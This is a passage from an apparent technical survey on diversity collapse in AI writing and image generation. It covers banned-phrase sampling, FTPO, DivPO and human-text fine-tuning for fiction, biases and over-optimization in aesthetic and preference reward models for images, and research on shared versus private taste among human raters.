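The setting s runs from 0 (no ban) to 1 (effectively a total ban). Suppose s is 0.2 and the user wants an essay on tapestry weaving. The model gives "tapestry" a probability of 0.99, which the sampler cuts to 0.0099. The next most probable word, "mural", has a probability of 0.0005. The sampler discards any word less than a tenth as probable as the leading one, so it discards "mural" and still picks "tapestry".

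This backtracking cut the amount of text generated per second by 69% with a list of 1,000 phrases and by 96% with a list of 8,000.

To avoid that drawback, the researchers also developed a training method called Final Token Preference Optimization (FTPO). Each training example stops just before a banned phrase would begin. FTPO then raises the scores of several alternative next tokens above the score of the token that starts the phrase. It stops widening an alternative's lead once the lead reaches a set margin, and it penalizes changes to the scores of the rest of the vocabulary. The table compares FTPO with ordinary DPO on Gemma 3 12B.

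| Training and list size | Banned phrases removed | Writing quality | Long stories | Vocabulary diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 67.8 | 51.3 | 100 |
| FTPO, 2,000 | 92% | 68.9 | 47.5 | 101 |
| FTPO, 8,000 | 83% | 67.5 | 52.3 | 95 |
| DPO, 2,000 | 82% | 63.0 | 36.6 | 91 |
| DPO, 8,000 | 81% | 54.6 | 26.9 | 74 |

Language models gave both quality scores. DPO's poor results depend partly on its settings. A stronger penalty for departing from the original model reduced the damage but also removed fewer phrases.

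### What replaces a banned name

In *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction*, Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde (2026) studied which names models choose in place of those they can't use. They collected 44,782 stories by 20 models in four languages and measured the chance that two characters drawn at random from one model's stories share a name. With an ordinary prompt, that chance averaged 7.3%. Telling the models to avoid clichéd names did not reduce it.

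Giving each model a list of its 20 most common names to avoid worked better. The chance of a match on one of those names fell from 7.0% to 0.2%. But the chance of a match on any other name rose from about 0.3% to 1.4%, because the models began to overuse new names. Gemma began to overuse Hemlock, and a version of Gemma trained with FTPO began to overuse Fitzwilliam.

The paper concludes that lists of names to avoid move the repetition elsewhere instead of removing it. But in its data, newly common names replaced only about a sixth of the repetition that the ban removed. The names also became stranger. The share of characters whose first names appear in official records fell from 52% to 20% in English stories and from 43% to 9% in German ones. Llama 3.3 70B, which had rarely named its characters, began naming them when given a list of names to avoid, and used the name Zorvath for 78 of them.

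The researchers' own method keeps a running count of the names used. The model writes a story with placeholders for the names, then proposes five sets of names with probabilities. A program rejects any set containing a name already given to 2% of the model's characters. The method cut the chance of a match to 0.4%, and 44% of the names in English stories were still real ones. It used 3.3 times as many tokens as an ordinary prompt.

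Most of the reduction came from proposing several sets of names, which brought the chance down to 0.8% without the count. But in a run of 209 stories by one Qwen model, Elara stayed the most common name until the researchers added the count. Verbalized sampling doesn't take earlier stories into account, so it can't correct a preference that shows only across many of them.

### Why fewer clichés don't make better prose

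In one *Antislop* experiment, the researchers effectively disabled the margin at which FTPO stops. Training then removed 98% of the banned phrases, but the writing score fell from 67.8 to 19.6 and the text became unreadable, with the model repeating single words.

A less extreme failure is harder to detect. Suppose a model marks every tense moment with a bodily sensation. If a developer bans "her heart hammered against her ribs", the model may write "her pulse thudded in her throat" instead. The count of banned phrases falls, but the scene still has a stock reaction where a good writer might have had the character do something. A list of phrases also misses faults that involve no particular phrase, such as the unnecessary exposition that the LAMP editors often cut.

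The count can also penalize good sentences. Most overused phrases, like the goblin metaphors, are harmless in a single story, so removing one may not improve the story.

In the name study, three annotators, one of them the first author, compared pairs of stories without knowing which method had produced each. In 12 comparisons between the running-count method and the ordinary prompt, they found the running-count names more natural in six and the ordinary names more natural in two, with four ties. They judged the ordinary prompt's stories more creative in seven of the ten comparisons that weren't ties. Both results could easily be due to chance, so although the study shows that the names became more varied, it doesn't show that readers liked the stories more.

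*I Tried the AI Model Built to Fix AI Writing* (2026), Every's review of a new model built for writing, similarly found the model's prose less predictable but "not necessarily any better".

### Preference training that favors rare answers

Developers can also change the preference training that contributes to the narrowing. The ordinary DPO loss for a pair of texts is

loss = −ln σ(β × (change in winner − change in loser))

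Here "change" is the logarithm of the ratio of a text's new probability to its old one, and σ(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x)). This loss does not depend on whether the winner resembles the model's other stories.

*Diverse Preference Optimization* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) keeps this loss but chooses the pairs differently. Suppose a model writes ten stories for a prompt, and a reward model scores them from 1 to 9. Ordinary DPO would typically pair the 9 with the 1. The paper's method, DivPO, considers every story within a set distance of the top score as a possible winner, and every story within the same distance of the bottom score as a possible loser. If that distance is a quarter of the range, winners must score at least 7 and losers at most 3. DivPO then pairs the rarest of the possible winners with the most common of the possible losers. It can therefore reinforce an unusual story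 about a beekeeper that scores 7 instead of a more common one about a lighthouse that scores 9.

A response can count as rare because the model gives it a low probability, because it uses unusual words, or because a language model judges it to be rare. In one test, a Llama model invented characters, each with a name, a city and an occupation. When training used fresh outputs at every step, distinct first names made up 12% of the valid outputs after DPO and 52% after DivPO. Variety and quality did not conflict in this test, because any correctly formatted character earned the full reward. For stories, the DivPO paper reports a 74.6% increase in diversity, with win rates similar to those of standard methods.

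Chung, Padmakumar and colleagues (2025), in *Modifying Large Language Model Post-Training for Diverse Creative Writing*, keep the usual pairs and give more weight to those with an unusual winner:

loss = −δ × ln σ(β × (change in winner − change in loser))

The weight δ is the winner's average distance from the other texts written for the same prompt. The method needs at least three texts per prompt, because two texts are always equally far from each other.

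This weighting can reverse the majority's preference. Suppose 60% of readers prefer a conventional story and 40% prefer an unusual one that has twice the weight. The conventional story then contributes 0.6 × 1 to training and the unusual one 0.4 × 2, so the model learns to favor the unusual story as if 57% of readers had preferred it. A developer may want this, but it partly replaces readers' judgment with a preference for novelty.

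Chung and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on stories and votes from r/WritingPrompts. Its output was about as diverse as the human stories in the dataset and close in quality to that of GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1. Quality dropped when the training data had too few stories per prompt, but either a small change to the loss or better training stories fixed this.

Other methods score a group of answers together. *Post-training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses* (Chen, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) uses a determinantal point process, which gives a group a low score if its members are nearly the same, even if each would score well alone.

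Each of these methods can increase only the kind of variety it measures. *Rethinking Post-training Diversity Collapse*, a workshop paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, examined two features of stories that word counts and embeddings may miss, the emotional arc and the type of opening. A story about a beekeeper and one about a pilot, for example, may share few words but both move from grief to quiet acceptance. Variety in both features still collapsed in models trained with methods meant to preserve diversity. The paper tentatively attributes the collapse to preferences hidden in the training signal, which training amplifies. If that is right, adding arcs and openings to the measure might fix the collapse in those two features but not in others.

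### Human texts as the training signal

A developer can also train on human stories directly, without asking anyone to compare drafts. In supervised fine-tuning, the loss is

loss = −ln (probability the model gives to the human text)

When a model trains on human stories, each word the author chose is the correct answer for its position, so training needs no judge or reward model. This makes the model less likely to exaggerate a habit. Suppose 60% of human stories open with a storm and 40% with a letter. A model that matches those proportions has an average loss of 0.67 on the choice of opening. One that opens with a storm 94% of the time has a loss of 1.16, because it gives letters a probability of only 6%. A reward that slightly favored storms would push the model towards 94%, whereas this loss pulls it back to 60%.

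Fine-tuning can also restore a voice. Expert readers preferred human imitations of an author to a model's, but training the model on the author's complete books reversed that preference. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* tests the effect on variety. It divides the chance that two of a model's answers match by the same chance for human answers, so 1 is the human level and higher values mean too little variety. Before fine-tuning, three of the four models scored between 1.6 and 2.9 on three public-opinion surveys. On programming tasks, where the measure is similarity instead of an exact match, the four scored between 0.74 and 1.64. Fine-tuning on human answers moved the ratios towards 1 from above and below.

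The paper also proves that the gap between the two probabilities can't exceed the square root of the KL divergence between the human texts and the model's. This bound is weak for fiction because the divergence adds up over every token. An average divergence of only 0.01 per token comes to 5 over a 500-token story, which gives a bound of about 2.2. Two probabilities can never differ by more than 1, so a bound that high has no effect. The results on surveys and programming tasks don't show whether fine-tuning restores human variety in fiction either.

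Whole novels are harder to learn from because a short prompt gives almost no information about the thousandth paragraph. In *Towards Human-Level Book-Writing Capability*, Zierstek, Batelic and colleagues (2026) address this by adding plans between the prompt and the text. They used language models to summarize about 6,000 public-domain novels, first by scene, then by chapter and as whole books, and to score every scene from 0 to 100 on seven qualities, including action, dialogue and pacing. Training ran in the opposite direction, from a prompt to an outline, then to detailed machine-written plans and finally to the novelist's own prose.

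The resulting model scored above GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 in the team's evaluation of writing quality. It follows the prompt and its own plan less reliably over long texts. Most of the training books are old because newer ones are still under copyright, so the model may have learned dated writing habits along with human ones.

Imitation has a ceiling. A model that copied its training stories perfectly would write stories as good as those, on average, and nothing in the loss would reward it for writing better ones. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Right in the Right Way*, try to raise the ceiling by adding a judge. A language model compares each new story with a human one for the same prompt. A second model, the discriminator, learns to tell human stories from generated ones, using short descriptions of them. The reward is

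reward = (1 if the judge prefers the new story, otherwise 0) × probability that the story is human

The second factor can detect repetition that doesn't show up in any single preference pair. Suppose lighthouses appear in 1% of human stories and 50% of the model's, and the discriminator has no other evidence. It would then estimate the chance that a lighthouse story is human at 1 / (1 + 50), or about 2%, so even a lighthouse story that wins its comparison receives almost no reward. If the model cuts its lighthouses to 1%, the estimate rises to 50% and the penalty disappears. Because the discriminator keeps training alongside the writing model, it can also learn to spot whatever replaces the lighthouse, which a fixed list of banned phrases can't do.

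This method raised an 8-billion-parameter Llama model's win rate against human stories from 2% to 22%, as judged by GPT-5.5, which was not the judge used in training. The model's stories were also more varied, and closer to human ones in features such as tone, than those of a model trained with the judge alone. Training with the discriminator alone preserved the human features but did worse on quality. The human texts therefore kept the model's style from drifting away from human writing, while the judge drove most of the improvement in quality.

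Developers also have to decide which human texts deserve imitation, because the training loss doesn't measure quality. Damani and colleagues kept Reddit stories that other users had scored highly. Zierstek and colleagues started with the 300 most downloaded novels on Project Gutenberg, a free online library, though the loss would work equally well on the 300 least downloaded.

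## Aesthetic predictors as rewards for image generators

An aesthetic predictor is a model that estimates how attractive people will find an image. In 2022, some developers of image generators used a very small one to choose which human work their models should imitate. Stable Diffusion, one of the first widely used open image generators, learned from pictures selected by such a predictor. Developers have since used predictors' scores as rewards, which has caused many of the same side effects that reward models have on fiction.

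### From a picture to a rating

Schuhmann (2022), in *LAION-Aesthetics*, describes the best-known predictor, which he built for LAION, a non-profit that publishes training data. It works in two steps. CLIP, a model from OpenAI, turns the picture into an embedding, in this case a vector of 768 numbers. The predictor then multiplies each number by a learned weight and adds up the results:

predicted rating = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₇₆₈x₇₆₈

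Training sets the weights so that the sums come close to people's 1-to-10 ratings. Schuhmann also tried more complex networks, and some predicted the ratings slightly better, but he kept the linear version because he preferred the pictures it ranked highest.

This formula doesn't include the prompt. If all the vectors have the same length, the one pointing in the direction of the weights gets the highest rating. A generator trained only on this rating therefore has the same target for every prompt.

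LAION scored 2.37 billion pictures that had English captions. About a quarter of them, roughly 600 million, scored at least 5, and the first version of Stable Diffusion trained on those. Only 625,000, or about one in 3,800, scored at least 6.5.

### Whose ratings, and which art scores low

*The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment* (Taylor, Agnew and colleagues, 2026) traced where the ratings came from. About 60% of the training pictures were photographs from DPChallenge, an English-language photo competition site. Its members rated them between 2002 and 2012. Another 34% were AI images generated and rated by AI enthusiasts, 50 of whom supplied 87% of the ratings. Eighteen volunteers rated the remaining pictures, a set of logos.

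These groups did not all answer the same question. DPChallenge members judged photographs in themed contests, and those on themes such as fear tended to get lower ratings, so the predictor may have learned to give dark subjects lower scores. Each photograph had about 210 votes, and the ones that divided voters were often unconventional. LAION trained on the average rating, so a photograph that half the voters loved and half hated counts as mediocre.

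Taylor and colleagues then scored 81,444 artworks from WikiArt, an online art encyclopedia.

| Group | Pictures | Median score | Share scoring 6.5 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edouard Cortès (French street scenes) | 214 | 7.09 | 97% |
| All cityscapes | 4,602 | 5.97 | 12% |
| Realism | 10,733 | 5.87 | 6% |
| Pablo Picasso | 762 | 5.51 | 0.1% |
| Cubism | 2,235 | 5.50 | 0.5% |
| Salvador Dalí | 479 | 5.17 | 0% |
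| Abstract paintings | 4,968 | 4.94 | 0% |

Taylor and colleagues also scored 249,351 images from the Metropolitan Museum of Art. Only 177 scored 6.5 or higher, including 55 by the Japanese printmakers Hokusai and Hiroshige. None of the 177 came from the departments of African, Islamic, Egyptian, or Greek and Roman art. They conclude that the predictor reproduces an "imperial gaze", which judges art by white, Western taste.

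The museum comparison does not separate culture from medium, because those departments hold many three-dimensional objects. European sculpture and decorative arts also scored badly, with a median of 4.72, against 4.71 for the arts of Africa, the ancient Americas and Oceania. Islamic art passed a lower threshold of 6 more often than European sculpture and decorative arts did (15 of 13,054 images against 12 of 37,709). The audit is therefore better evidence of a preference for realistic, flat pictures than of a preference for Western art. A developer who filters with the predictor will still lose most of the art from traditions that worked mainly in carving, metal or clay.

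The filter also affects which people appear. In LAION's data, captions that mention women are overrepresented among pictures scoring at least 6.5, and captions that mention men or LGBTQ+ people are underrepresented.

### Predictors that read the prompt

From 2023, researchers trained image reward models that take the picture and the prompt as input. They adapted models such as CLIP to predict which of two pictures for the same prompt a person would choose, usually with the Bradley–Terry formula. *ImageReward* (2023) had trained annotators rate each picture for its match to the prompt, fidelity and harmlessness, and then rank the pictures for each prompt. For *Pick-a-Pic* (2023), Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues built a free web app where people generated pictures from their own prompts and picked their favorites. They trained a reward model called PickScore on these choices.

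The Human Preference Score series moved to larger and more carefully screened collections. For the third version, *HPSv3* (Ma, Shui and colleagues, 2025), annotators first had to match professional artists' choices on at least 16 of 20 test pairs. The largest collection discussed here belongs to Arena, the company behind the LM Arena website, where visitors also compare images. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (Ban, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) used Arena's votes to train a reward model with 27 billion parameters.

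| Reward model | Year | Comparisons | Judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageReward | 2023 | 137,000 | Trained annotators |
| PickScore | 2023 | 584,000 | 4,375 users of the web app |
| HPS v2 | 2023 | 798,000 | Annotators |
| HPSv3 | 2025 | 1.17 million | 9 to 19 screened annotators per pair, plus Midjourney users' own choices |
| Arena reward model | 2026 | About 5 million | Visitors to Arena |

PickScore predicted users' choices with 70.5% accuracy, compared with 68.0% for human judges. Kirstain and colleagues call this superhuman, but the test had only 500 pairs, so the 2.5-point gap could easily be due to chance. The human judges were also the researchers' friends and colleagues, and they didn't know what the user had in mind. Guessing would score 56.8% on this test because of how it counts ties, and LAION's predictor scored the same.

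HPSv3 reached 76.9% on its own test pairs. Average agreement between its annotators was 76.5%, up from 59.9% for the previous version. Part of that increase came from the entrance test, which removed people whose taste differed from the artists'. Agreement also depends on which pictures people compare. *Human Preference Score v2* (2023) found that it was lower when the two generators were similar in quality. In *Verifiable Visual Rewards Transfer from Synthetic Scenes to Natural Prompts* (2026), pairwise agreement among three annotators was 83.8% when neither person chose a tie, and kappa was 0.49 when ties counted as a third answer. Those prompts mostly tested composition, which leaves less room for taste.

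Progress on ImageReward's test pairs seems to have stalled. The original model scored 65.1% in 2023, HPSv3 scored 66.8% in 2025, and the new method in *Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling* (2026) scored 66.3%. Disagreement among the annotators may keep any model from scoring much higher. The 2026 paper also found that none of the earlier models trained on human preferences was good at both predicting those preferences and reasoning about what a picture shows.

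Accuracy can fall sharply on pictures from elsewhere. *Anthropogenic Regional Adaptation in Multimodal Vision-Language Model* (2026) tested four reward models on SEA-VL, a collection of Southeast Asian images. Across 500 pairs, the best model chose the picture people had rated higher 46.6% of the time, no better than chance. The human ratings averaged several categories, so beauty was only part of what they measured.

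### How a score trains a generator

A diffusion model starts with random noise and removes a little of it at each step until a picture remains. To apply reinforcement learning, researchers treat each denoising step as an action, in which the model takes the prompt and the current noisy picture and produces a slightly cleaner one. *Optimizing Stochastic Policy Geometry for Few-Step Flow Reinforcement Learning* (2026) credits this approach to Black and colleagues. The reward model scores only the finished picture. If the score is high, training makes every step that led to the picture more probable, much as it reinforces every token of a high-scoring story.

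Many recent generators are flow models, which learn a direction of travel between noise and pictures. At time t, the training input is a blend:

blend = (1 − t) × picture + t × noise

The model learns to predict the difference between the noise and the picture, and generates a picture by following that difference backwards from noise in a series of steps. These steps are normally deterministic, so the same starting noise always gives the same picture, and training has no useful probabilities to raise or lower. *Flow-GRPO* (2025) solves this by adding some randomness to each step. The generator can then produce a group of different pictures for one prompt, which GRPO compares as it does drafts of a story.

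Its successors mostly try to make this more efficient. *OP-GRPO* (2026) also learns from pictures made by earlier versions of the generator, and *AdaGRPO* (2026) adapts the training to what the generator can already do. DiffusionNFT, the method Ban and colleagues use, avoids step probabilities altogether. It adds fresh noise to the finished pictures and trains the generator to predict the correct direction for good pictures and to move away from it for bad ones. Suppose the old model predicts 0 for one component of the direction, and the correct value is 1. With the setting Ban and colleagues chose, the loss for a picture with weight r between 0 and 1 is

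loss = r × (new prediction − 1)² + (1 − r) × (−new prediction − 1)²

This is smallest when the new prediction is 2r − 1. The best picture in a group, with r near 1, pulls the prediction towards 1. An average one, with r = 0.5, leaves it at 0, and a bad one pushes it towards −1.

Developers can also train directly on pairs of pictures, one preferred and one rejected. Diffusion-DPO adapts direct preference optimization, which normally uses the probability of each finished picture. That probability is too hard to compute, so Diffusion-DPO adds noise to both pictures and measures how well the model removes it. It trains the model to improve more on the preferred picture than on the rejected one, measuring improvement on each against the starting model.

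Because the reward model is a neural network that takes pixels as input, developers can also calculate how a tiny change to each pixel would affect the score and pass that information back into the generator. This method, which has no simple equivalent for text, is fast, but it makes small flaws in the reward model easy to exploit.

### What over-optimized pictures look like

Chen, Hu and colleagues (2025) named the visual version of narrowing "preference mode collapse" in *Taming Preference Mode Collapse via Directional Decoupling Alignment in Diffusion Reinforcement Learning*. They trained FLUX.1, an open image generator, with HPS v2.1 as the reward. The trained model produced glossy, overexposed pictures with nearly identical faces, even when the prompts described different people. Prompts for dark or black-and-white pictures produced the same bright look.

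To measure this, the team wrote 3,200 prompts for particular kinds of people, art styles, layouts and lighting. The table gives two of their four measures of variety and GenEval, which tests whether the requested objects appear correctly. Higher is better in every column.

| Training | HPS v2.1 score | GenEval | Range of art styles | Range of light and color |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.310 | 0.663 | 0.179 | 0.408 |
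| Flow-GRPO on HPS v2.1 | 0.367 | 0.517 | 0.044 | 0.168 |
| Flow-GRPO on HPS v2.1 and CLIP | 0.343 | 0.636 | 0.133 | 0.316 |
| D²-Align on HPS v2.1 | 0.343 | 0.636 | 0.253 | 0.412 |

Training with Flow-GRPO on HPS v2.1 alone raised the reward by 18% and cut the range of styles by three quarters. The pictures' score on an aesthetic predictor not used in training fell from 6.42 to 5.89, so the loss of variety did not come with a gain in beauty. Because the prompts include explicit instructions to produce variety, the benchmark measures failure to follow instructions as much as loss of imagination.

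*DiverseGRPO* (2025) attributes the loss of variety in generated images to scoring each image on its own. If frontal portraits score slightly higher on average than profiles, and nothing else restrains the training, the generator eventually produces only frontal portraits.

Other reward models produce different faults. When Ma and colleagues used PickScore to choose among candidates over several rounds, the final pictures had oversaturated colors. In Ban and colleagues' experiments, the generator put garbled writing on a napkin when the prompt asked for no text. It also produced a near-photograph when the prompt asked for a storybook illustration.

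The preference for attractive faces is the clearest example of how a human bias can enter a reward. In *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards*, Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett (2026) asked 47 people to rank sets of four faces presented as AI-generated, though half were real photographs. Among the real photographs, people tended to give higher ranks to the faces they later rated as more attractive. This tendency was weaker but persisted when the instructions asked about image quality instead of aesthetic preference. Because people rated attractiveness after ranking the faces, some may have adjusted their ratings to match their rankings.

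The reward models had the same bias. When the researchers edited 40 facial attributes one at a time, "attractive" correlated most strongly with the score in four of five preference models, with correlations from 0.49 for MPS to 0.68 for HPS v2.1. The exception was ImageReward, at 0.30, whose annotators rated fidelity before ranking. LAION's predictor did not show this pattern.

This bias can override the prompt. The open generator PixArt-α could follow the prompt "a photo of an unattractive face", producing pictures with an average predicted attractiveness of 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1. Adjusting only the starting noise, over 20 steps, to raise the HPS v2.1 score increased that average to 0.87. The score is supposed to reflect how well a picture fits the prompt, but it rose as the pictures stopped fitting it.

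### Remedies and their results

The simplest remedy is to add a second reward for following the prompt. In Chen and colleagues' table, adding CLIP recovered most of the lost GenEval score but only some of the variety. *Density-Aware Reward Scaling* (2026), which still uses LAION's predictor as a reward, gives a picture no reward at all unless CLIP rates its match to the prompt above a threshold.

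D²-Align, Chen and colleagues' own method, changes how the reward model reads the prompt. They had noticed that glossy pictures lost some of their inflated score if they added the word "realistic" to the prompt. Instead of choosing such words by hand, they learn a vector b that raises the scores of the untrained generator's pictures when they combine it with the prompt's vector. They then freeze b and train the generator on the altered score. Ignoring some rescaling, their formula is

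altered prompt vector = prompt vector + 2b

The vector may work because it captures what the original pictures have in common, so the altered score rewards images that stay close to them. D²-Align matched the run with CLIP on the HPS v2.1 score and GenEval, and it produced nearly twice the range of styles, though the team created the benchmark that measured this variety. D²-Align also did best in the team's user study.

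SRPO, the method in *Directly Aligning the Full Diffusion Trajectory with Fine-Grained Human Preference* (2025), works mainly through the text given to the reward model with each picture. For aesthetic predictors that take only a picture as input, the paper instead compares each picture's score with that of a slightly noisy copy, to penalize the predictor's overall bias. When Chen and colleagues tested SRPO with HPS v2.1, it preserved far more variety than Flow-GRPO. But its pictures scored lower on HPS v2.1 than those the generator made before SRPO training, so it may have kept the variety partly by optimizing the reward less.

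For faces, Mannering and colleagues subtracted the part of the score that attractiveness predicts. On Stable Diffusion 3.5 images, this cut the correlation between attractiveness and the HPSv3 score from 0.33 to 0.09. They did not train a generator on the corrected score, so it is unclear whether such training would still lead it to favor attractive faces.

Ban and colleagues combine several rewards. The first two are the preference score and the share of a checklist of requested details that the picture gets right, as judged by a model that reads images. The second reward can encourage clutter. Given a prompt describing toys that appear only as shapes in the steam from a teacup, a generator trained on these two rewards added a solid wooden horse. A third reward therefore penalizes unrequested additions, but only for prompts that leave little room for them, such as one for a spaceship with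 "no background". The penalty doesn't apply to more open prompts such as "Cat in red moccasins".

They handle known faults such as garbled text with a veto. If a detector finds the fault in a picture, any positive preference score becomes zero and a negative score stays the same. Avoiding the fault earns no bonus, so the generator can't collect reward just by passing the detector. With the veto, the trained generator beat the original in 63% of comparisons judged by a Gemini model. When the veto was replaced with a bonus for avoiding the fault, it won 53%.

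| Training of FLUX.2 | Win rate against the untrained generator |
|---|---|
| Checklist only | 37% |
| Preference score only | 51% |
| Both | 59% |
| Both, plus penalty for unrequested additions | 64% |
| Average of that model and one trained with the veto | 66% |

The fourth recipe also improved when its reward model was trained on more votes, winning 54% of comparisons with 10,000 votes, 61% with 100,000 and 64% with the full collection. Visitors to Arena also preferred the final model. Its rating was 69 points higher than the original's, which corresponds to winning about 60% of direct comparisons. Arena's visitors also supplied the training votes, so a different group of people might respond differently.

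### Asking for an ugly picture

Some users want a picture that most people would dislike, such as a blurred photograph or a painting with clashing colors. *Position* (Guo, Qian et al., 2025) rewrote 300 ordinary captions to request qualities that count as bad under rating guidelines, and generated one picture from each original caption and one from each rewritten version. It then tested whether reward models could identify which picture better fit the rewritten prompt. A large language model supplied the reference answers, and its ratings agreed well with people's.

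HPSv3 was the best of the three models at predicting ordinary preferences but the worst at recognizing an unusual request. It chose correctly 38.1% of the time, compared with 85.1% for PickScore and 91.3% for CLIP, which had no training on preferences. The published scores imply that the requested picture was the right answer in about nine pairs out of ten, so always choosing that picture would do nearly as well as CLIP. On a measure that this strategy can't inflate, where chance is 0.5, CLIP scored 0.81, PickScore 0.71 and HPSv3 0.39.

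The same happened with emotions. Guo and colleagues edited happy faces to look angry, afraid or sad, and compared the two versions using a prompt for the negative emotion. HPSv3 scored the edited face higher 19% of the time for anger, 32% for fear and 44% for sadness. A version of FLUX trained on HPS v2.1 and CLIP could still produce happy faces when prompted for them, but often produced neutral or cheerful ones when prompted for anger.

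HPSv3 also gives human art low scores. Munch's *The Scream* gets 5.23, while polished AI pictures often score between 10 and 15. About 10,000 paintings averaged 5.86, which would have placed them tenth of twelve on the HPSv3 leaderboard of image generators in August 2025. This ranking is only a rough guide because the paintings and the generators had different prompts. A closer comparison used 2,928 photographs with deliberate blur, grain or extreme exposure. HPSv3 scored each photograph and a clean AI picture of the same subject, using a prompt that asked for the photograph's style. The clean pictures scored 5.9 points higher on average.

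These photographs came from DPChallenge, which also supplied most of the training pictures for LAION's predictor. Whether a predictor gives polished pictures high ratings therefore depends on how developers turn judgments into a score, as well as on the source of the pictures. HPSv3 used annotated pairs for training only when confidence in the majority's choice exceeded 95%, which removes the pairs people disagree about.

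Guo and colleagues accept that a default style most people enjoy is a sensible product decision for prompts that leave the style open. They object to a default that persists after the user has asked for something else, and they point out that Google's Nano Banana generator handles both conventional and deliberately ugly requests well.

FLUX Krea followed the unusual prompts better than the other versions in the FLUX family. One company had trained it to its own team's taste instead of a general average. But it also started from a version with less aesthetic training than the others, which may explain its success more than the team's taste does.

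## Disagreement among readers and personalized models of taste

The company that tuned FLUX Krea had to satisfy only one team's taste. Most developers serve many people who disagree, and the right response depends on why they disagree.

Readers may disagree about a story because one of them didn't read it properly. They may also share a standard but judge imperfectly whether the story meets it, as when two editors both want a convincing ending but differ over whether this one is convincing. Or they may want different things, such as jokes or long descriptions of the sea. Collecting more judgments averages out carelessness and errors in applying a shared standard, but averaging over differences in taste ignores some readers' preferences.

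### What repeat judgments reveal

Asking the same person the same question twice, as Saravanan and colleagues proposed, helps to separate settled tastes from carelessness and close calls. Careful readers contradict themselves mostly when the two texts are close in quality, but careless readers often do so even when one text is plainly broken. Researchers therefore often include questions that any attentive reader would get right.

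Self-consistency also limits how much different people can agree. In *Inter-rater agreement in trait judgements from faces*, the same person's two ratings of how masculine or feminine a face looked correlated at 0.87, and different people's ratings correlated at 0.79, so nearly all the stable variation in those ratings was shared between people. For dominance, the correlations were 0.62 and 0.37, which leaves much more room for personal standards.

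People who remember their first answer could look more consistent than they are, but *The intrinsic variance of beauty judgment* found that memory has only a small effect on repeated ratings of pictures.

However, repeat judgments can't distinguish taste from a permanent blind spot. A reader who never notices clichés will choose clichéd stories consistently, and the analysis will count this as her taste.

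### Shared taste, private taste and noise

Average ratings can be stable even when individuals disagree, as with panels of creativity judges. Hönekopp (2006), in *Once More*, showed that psychologists had long been wrong to infer from highly reliable average ratings that people largely agree about which faces are attractive. In *Intense Beauty Requires Intense Pleasure*, average beauty ratings of images had a reliability of 0.976, although a typical person's ratings correlated with other people's at about 0.40.

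Hönekopp separated the parts of a rating:

rating = overall average + the face's general appeal + the judge's leniency + this judge's particular liking for this face + noise

Variation in general appeal measures shared taste, and variation in particular liking measures private taste. Each judge has to rate every face at least twice, because a single rating can't separate a particular liking from noise. The private share of stable taste is then

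private variance / (private variance + shared variance)

In the first experiment, about 30 people rated 77 faces twice, a week apart. The variance from private taste was 0.69 and the variance from shared taste was 0.72, so private taste made up 49% of their sum. A rater's overall leniency is harder to classify, since someone who gives low scores may dislike the faces or just use the scale differently. Leniency doesn't matter for preference pairs, because it cancels out when the same rater judges both items.

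*Private and Shared Taste in Art and Face Appreciation* (Leder, Goller et al., 2016) applied the method to 100 abstract paintings and 100 male faces. The judges were young women, mostly psychology students.

| Ratings | Shared taste | Private taste | Leniency | Noise | Private share of stable taste |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hönekopp, faces | 34% | 33% | 13% | 18% | 49% |
| Leder and colleagues, faces | 45% | 26% | 10% | 18% | 36% |
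| Leder and colleagues, abstract paintings | 16% | 47% | 13% | 23% | 74% |

Noise was only slightly greater for the paintings than for the faces, so carelessness can't explain why people disagreed so much more about art.

Leder and colleagues asked a second group to ignore their own taste and rate what other people would like. For the paintings, the private share fell only from 74% to 68%. People evidently also disagree about what others like, so a developer can't remove differences of taste by asking judges which story most readers would prefer.

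Vessel, Maurer and colleagues (2018) found the same contrast across more kinds of picture in *Stronger shared taste for natural aesthetic domains*. A later paper, *Continuous ratings of movie watching reveal idiosyncratic dynamics of aesthetic enjoyment*, lists agreement scores for still images, which measure how closely one person's ratings follow the average of everyone else's. The scores were 0.85 for faces, 0.60 for landscapes, about 0.39 for architecture and 0.31 for artworks. When Vessel and colleagues compared landscapes directly with building exteriors, each person's own ratings were equally consistent for both, but people agreed with one another more about the landscapes.

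Their explanation is that faces and landscapes matter to everyone's daily decisions, so people come to value similar features in them. Art and architecture have no such common use, and each person judges them based on different past experiences. The experiments show the difference in agreement but don't test this explanation.

The private share also depends heavily on which items people compare. It rose to 84% when Hönekopp analyzed only the faces with middling average ratings, and fell to 35% with only the most and least attractive faces. Private variance was similar in the two groups, at 0.64 and 0.68, but shared variance was 0.13 for the middling faces and 1.26 for the extremes. Two competent drafts by the same writing model are more like the middling faces. As models stop writing obviously bad stories, taste should account for more of the remaining disagreement, even if readers don't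 change.

There is less evidence on writing. In *Individual Ratings of Vividness Predict Aesthetic Appeal in Poetry*, Belfi, Vessel and Starr had people rate haiku and sonnets (more than 400 people, according to the Max Planck Society's *Pictures in your head*). Participants disagreed strongly about which poems were appealing but generally agreed about how positive or negative each poem was, so they must have been reading with some care. Vivid imagery was the best predictor of appeal. *The Influence of Sensory Modality on Aesthetic Judgments of Poetry*, by Frame, Mehl and colleagues, also found low agreement about which poems appeal.

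In *LiteraryTaste*, Chung, Padmakumar and colleagues (2025) paid 60 people $100 each to choose the passage they preferred in each of 100 pairs. The 150-word passages came from old and modern fiction, poetry, amateur stories and language models. Agreement between readers, measured by kappa, averaged 0.14, within the range found among general readers in the experiment with imitations of admired authors. Nobody judged the same pair twice, so this figure can't separate differences in taste from inconsistency in each person's choices. Some preferences were still widespread. When one passage was by a person and the other by a model, only six of the 60 favored the human text overall.

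### A story that nobody likes best

Suppose a model can write a plain story, a lyrical one or a comic one, and its readers fall into two equal groups.

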